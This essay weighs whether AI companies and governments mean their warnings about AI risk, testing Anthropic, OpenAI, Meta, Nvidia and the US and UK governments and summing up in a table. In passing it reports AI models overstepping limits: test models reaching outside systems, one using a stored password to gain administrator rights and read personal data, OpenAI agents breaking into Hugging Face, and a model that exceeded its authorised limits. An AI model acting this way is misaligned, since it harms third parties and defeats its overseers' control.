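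The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally. It also found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. In June the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said they would support a pause in some form, but none had specified what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

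The ranking gives some support to the idea that warnings predict conduct, though it is weaker evidence about motives. The company that warns most came first, and Mistral, whose leaders tend to play down frontier risks, came last. But the institute that publishes the index also organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so it isn't neutral about which dangers matter. Companies also gain credit for answering the institute's survey. Four companies didn't answer it, including all three with failing grades, so their lower grades may partly reflect the missing answers rather than worse practices.

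### What Anthropic has given up

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed nine things that made him wonder what kind of company Anthropic was. They included the abandoned pledge, $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied with his own list, which included supporting SB 53, holding back the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi discusses both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

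Much of this record fits both readings. A company might buy $500 billion of computing because it wants to get rich, or because it thinks a careful developer should be in the lead. Amodei himself pointed out that people could find an ulterior motive for everything on his list. The clash with the Pentagon is the hardest item to explain that way.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, because this could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the declaration in September.

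The refusal is moderate evidence of sincerity about surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than about extinction. A strategic company might have expected such a dispute to attract customers and recruits, but it would also have expected a long fight with the federal government, and could have ended that fight by giving in.

The line Anthropic drew was also fairly narrow. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements" and mentioned a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system. He added that the use didn't cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

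The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is harder to judge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. But it also notes that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October mentioned a delay of "more than a month", apparently the same one. Buyers could therefore read about it more than three weeks before trading began, which weakens the complaint that Anthropic kept quiet until it had their money. A false statement in a prospectus is also legally risky, so some delay probably did happen.

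Anthropic gave investors and readers of Amodei's essay slightly different reasons for the delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company told investors it was protecting its model weights and intellectual property from theft. In the essay, Amodei also cited alignment and described the delay as holding the company to a higher standard of safety. Preventing theft by a hostile government would benefit the public, but any company would guard an asset worth billions for commercial reasons.

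A rough calculation suggests that a six-week delay in releasing new models could cost Anthropic nearly $4 billion in a quarter. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* says that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, and that revenue had grown 45% in three months. If all that growth came from new models, and the delay pushed all of it back, revenue would be about 16% lower than it would have been (1 ÷ 1.45^(6/13) ≈ 0.84). Starting from third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, the same growth rate would bring the next quarter's revenue to about $24.4 billion, and 16% of that is nearly $4 billion.

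The true cost is probably lower, since Anthropic kept releasing models it had already trained, including two on 9 November. Investors didn't seem to expect a large loss either, though the shares' rise on 30 November is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy them that day. According to WPXI, Amodei himself argues that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. More than 100 staff also moved to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Together, these facts are weak evidence of sincerity.

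In August Anthropic had also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The motive isn't clear from the decision, because a company would do this if it feared another break-in or if it wanted to avoid more embarrassing incidents before selling shares. Running fewer tests also leaves a company with fewer bad results to disclose.

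The commitment to embedded evaluators is a better sign, because Anthropic made it regardless of what its rivals did, and Amodei says the company has begun working with such evaluators. But Anthropic also wanted control over what some evaluators could publish, which weakens this evidence. The company's donations to Public First's campaign for stricter rules are less informative, because a company that only wanted to burden its rivals might also have donated.

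### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can sue over false or missing statements in a prospectus, so a prospectus is a good place to check a chief executive's warnings. Anthropic's devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had discussed how lawyers would handle a risk of ending civilisation. The prospectus includes that risk and adds that people inside Anthropic share the concern.

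Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with this estimate but less alarming in tone. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and wants to sound like a normal business. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that failing to manage AI safety could hurt its brand and operating results. A prospectus is supposed to tell shareholders what could happen to their money, so it includes such risks even though they sound absurd next to the end of humanity.

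Legal liability is a weaker check here than it seems, because shareholders would find it much harder to sue a company for exaggerating a danger than for omitting one. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

A company also loses little by telling investors about the risk of extinction. An investor who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone still collects the whole profit in the other 80% of cases, and in the remaining 20% no other investment would have been any use. thezvi makes the same point about Anthropic's bonds and shares, which would perform identically if everyone died. The passages on extinction are therefore weak evidence of whether Amodei means what he says.

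Admissions that could lower the share price are more informative. Anthropic wrote that its safety measures could slow it down compared with less careful competitors, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. It also disclosed that four of its models had reached outside systems during tests. In one case, a model found a stored password, gained administrator rights on another organisation's system and accessed someone's personal data. Hindustan Times says the company had not previously disclosed these incidents, though they sound much like the ones it announced in July.

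Anthropic played down such incidents when it might be blamed for them. It wrote to Congress that they were best understood as the result of misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, though it later retreated from that letter. In the prospectus, it blamed a testing partner's mistake and said it had found no evidence that the models deliberately tried to escape oversight. Yet when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei presented the attack as a preview of something much worse. Differences between the cases may justify some of this contrast, but Anthropic seems to stress the danger more when arguing for rules than when explaining its own mistakes. This is weak evidence that it frames safety issues strategically.

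The prospectus and the November essay differ most on AI that improves itself. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors that its core business plan is to have its models build their successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Five weeks later, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of such self-improvement.

His request that Congress restrict the centre of Anthropic's business plan is weak evidence of sincerity. Someone who feels forced to do something dangerous because competitors will do it anyway has a good reason to want a law against it, and an insincere company would have less reason to ask for one. He could still be a hypocrite, and Anthropic might also gain from a limit that kept companies in their current ranking.

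Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, is some evidence of strategic motives, because it would have set demanding conditions for halting a dangerous model and overridden much state law. The evidence is weak, since there are honest reasons to limit a government's power to halt training. thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposed broad preemption of state law in the November essay. His opposition would be more convincing if he had stated it before critics attacked the draft.

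Share sales can also change who controls a company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the directors. As thezvi notes, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders on matters the special share covers, so the founders will find it hard to blame those shareholders if Anthropic's warnings fade when its share price falls.

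### OpenAI's distant rules and nearby bills

In May 2023, Altman endorsed a licensing agency before the Senate. A month later, *TIME* published a document that OpenAI had sent to European officials in 2022, while they were working on the AI Act. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, one of its models at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself. European legislators later dropped wording that would have treated general-purpose models as inherently high-risk.

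The document is less damning than it looks, because OpenAI wrote it months before Altman spoke to the senators, and he wanted licences for models much more capable than GPT-3. But together the two positions amount to strict rules for products that didn't exist yet and light rules for products on sale. That combination would suit a strategic company very well, so it is weak evidence of strategy.

OpenAI's later actions are more revealing. It opposed SB 1047 and later asked for a federal override of state laws, while calling for an international body that, according to Daily Sabah, could limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Nobody has set up such a body, so OpenAI has given up nothing by supporting it, whereas California's legislators were about to pass SB 1047 when OpenAI opposed it. The index's reviewers told OpenAI to bring its policy positions into line with its safety commitments. This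 is moderate evidence that OpenAI's position is strategic, though a sincere company could also think that only an international rule would work.

OpenAI's emphasis has also followed the politics. It moved from the risk of extinction in 2023 to speed in 2025, under a president who wanted speed, and back to restraint in 2026. A change of mind could explain one of these shifts more easily than both, but the break-ins gave OpenAI a good reason for the second, so the evidence that the shifts were strategic is weak.

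OpenAI has also made expensive decisions for the sake of caution. It paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, according to Reuters, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

However, customers don't want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, and one that hacks into another company could get its developer into legal trouble. A developer that cared only about profit might have made the same decisions, so the pauses and the shelved release are weak evidence of sincerity. Withholding a model that worked perfectly for customers but could help someone build a weapon would be better evidence of concern for the public.

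In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The private email came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman had no AI product to advertise when he wrote it. The email is consistent with a sincere worry about who would control AI, but it also contains the argument that AI companies have used ever since to justify building it.

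In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to his co-founders that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He worried that an unscrupulous developer could use published research to build an unsafe system. He also wrote that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. The founders thus took the danger seriously in private, and knew that the openness they publicly presented as a principle also helped them hire.

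Both parties to the lawsuit had reasons to publish the emails that helped them, so the unpublished ones might give a different impression. The emails are moderate evidence that OpenAI's founders believed in the danger in 2015 and 2016. They are much weaker evidence about the company ten years later, after several founders, including Sutskever, had left.

### When reassurance pays

Meta's and Nvidia's reassurances match their interests as an open-weight developer and a chip seller. But they would also match if both companies were sincere, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to publish model weights or to sell chips without worrying.

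Watching someone whose incentives changed would be more informative. Yann LeCun kept dismissing fears of superhuman AI after he left Meta, which suggests his salary there wasn't the reason. But he then co-founded a start-up whose business depends on a different kind of AI, so he still has a commercial reason to say the leading models are overrated.

Meta's safety framework sets an unusually high bar for calling a model dangerous. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe could not happen without that model. Read literally, if two models could each help an attacker make the same weapon, neither would be critical, because the attacker could use the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

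In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and it helped his case by implying that companies can be trusted to stop themselves. His admission therefore deserves less weight than an admission of danger normally would from a company that usually offers reassurance. Outsiders can't tell whether safety was the main reason for the delay, or whether Meta also needed more time to finish the product.

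Meta does slightly worse on the liability test. It still opposed SB 1047 after legislators changed the bill to punish companies mainly for catastrophes they caused. That opposition is weak evidence of strategy, because a company sure that its models were safe had less to fear from the changed bill, though even an innocent company can lose money on lawsuits. The index's reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent, which make outsiders less likely to learn what its staff think.

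Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the September warnings "made up", yet Nvidia is one of the 13 organisations that had published a framework for managing serious AI risks. He could believe in some dangers and not in the ones Amodei described, so this is weak evidence that the company talks differently to different audiences.

Nvidia also has a stake in chip controls. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills to tighten the controls, amid fears that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached Beijing. On the same day, Nvidia said it was expanding its national security and control programmes. Huang was due before House and Senate committees that week, so Nvidia had a reason to announce this whether or not it took the danger seriously. Amodei has a stake too, because the bills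 would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

### Washington's free hand and London's missing bill

In September 2026 President Trump called talk of AI's risks to humanity a hoax. But in June his Commerce Department had cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, and it later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model (the Future of Life Institute describes both cases). Some of his officials evidently took at least one danger seriously enough to stop American companies from selling their products.

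Trump could reply that a foreign spy using an AI model to hack a power station is a real danger and human extinction is not. That distinction would explain the Commerce Department's orders, but it fits less well with the talks with China, where his treasury secretary put uncontrollable AI agents on the agenda. Officials may also disagree with each other, so the gap between Trump's speeches and his government's conduct is weak evidence that he plays down the danger for effect.

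The White House accord is weak evidence of whether he changed his mind. He may have signed it because the break-ins convinced him that companies needed more controls. Or he may have wanted to look responsible before an election in which AI was unpopular, without annoying the companies. The second explanation is slightly more likely, because he was still ridiculing the fears a few days before he signed, and because he gave up nothing by signing.

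The administration's preference for orders and voluntary accords over a statute also preserves its own discretion. Under a statute, companies would know when officials could block a model, and courts could enforce those limits. An export order lets officials decide case by case. The Pentagon's demand that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, including surveillance, fits this pattern. But most governments want discretion in defence whatever they think of AI, so this too is only weak evidence of strategy.

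Britain's government promised a binding AI law and has not delivered one. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto said the party would regulate the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July softened the promise, saying the new government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In September 2026 the government's update on AI still listed no such bill, and a parliamentary committee asked for one.

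The sincere explanation is that ministers are waiting for better evidence, or for the American government to act, because most of the companies are American. They may also not want a dispute over legislation to end the voluntary access that their AI Security Institute has to new models. The strategic explanation is that the promise was attractive in opposition, when they did not have to carry it out, and became inconvenient once they were ministers and wanted investment from the same companies. Governments also abandon plans because they run out of parliamentary time, so the absence of a bill after two years is weak evidence for the strategic explanation.

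Britain's AI safety institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of its American counterpart. That is a small sum for a government, and the spending also brings prestige and influence, so it is only weak evidence that British ministers are sincerely worried about AI safety.

### Results of the five tests

In the table, "sincere" means that the evidence favours the view that a company or government believes what it says, whether it warns of danger or says the danger is small. "Cannot be told" means that the evidence is missing or conflicting. Anthropic is marked "cannot be told" for persistence because it dropped its pledge when competition grew but kept warning after it had sold its shares.

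Multiplying the entries in a row would wrongly treat them as independent, since the same few executives or ministers are behind all of them.

| | Cost borne | Consistency across audiences | Private documents | Persistence | Rules that bind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sincere, moderate | Strategic, weak | Strategic, weak | Cannot be told | Sincere, weak |
| OpenAI | Sincere, weak | Strategic, weak | Sincere, moderate, but only for 2015–16 | Strategic, weak | Strategic, moderate |
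| Meta | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Strategic, weak |
| Nvidia | Cannot be told | Strategic, weak | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Cannot be told |
| US administration | Cannot be told | Strategic, weak | Cannot be told | Strategic, weak | Strategic, weak |
| UK government | Sincere, weak | Cannot be told | Cannot be told | Strategic, weak | Cannot be told |
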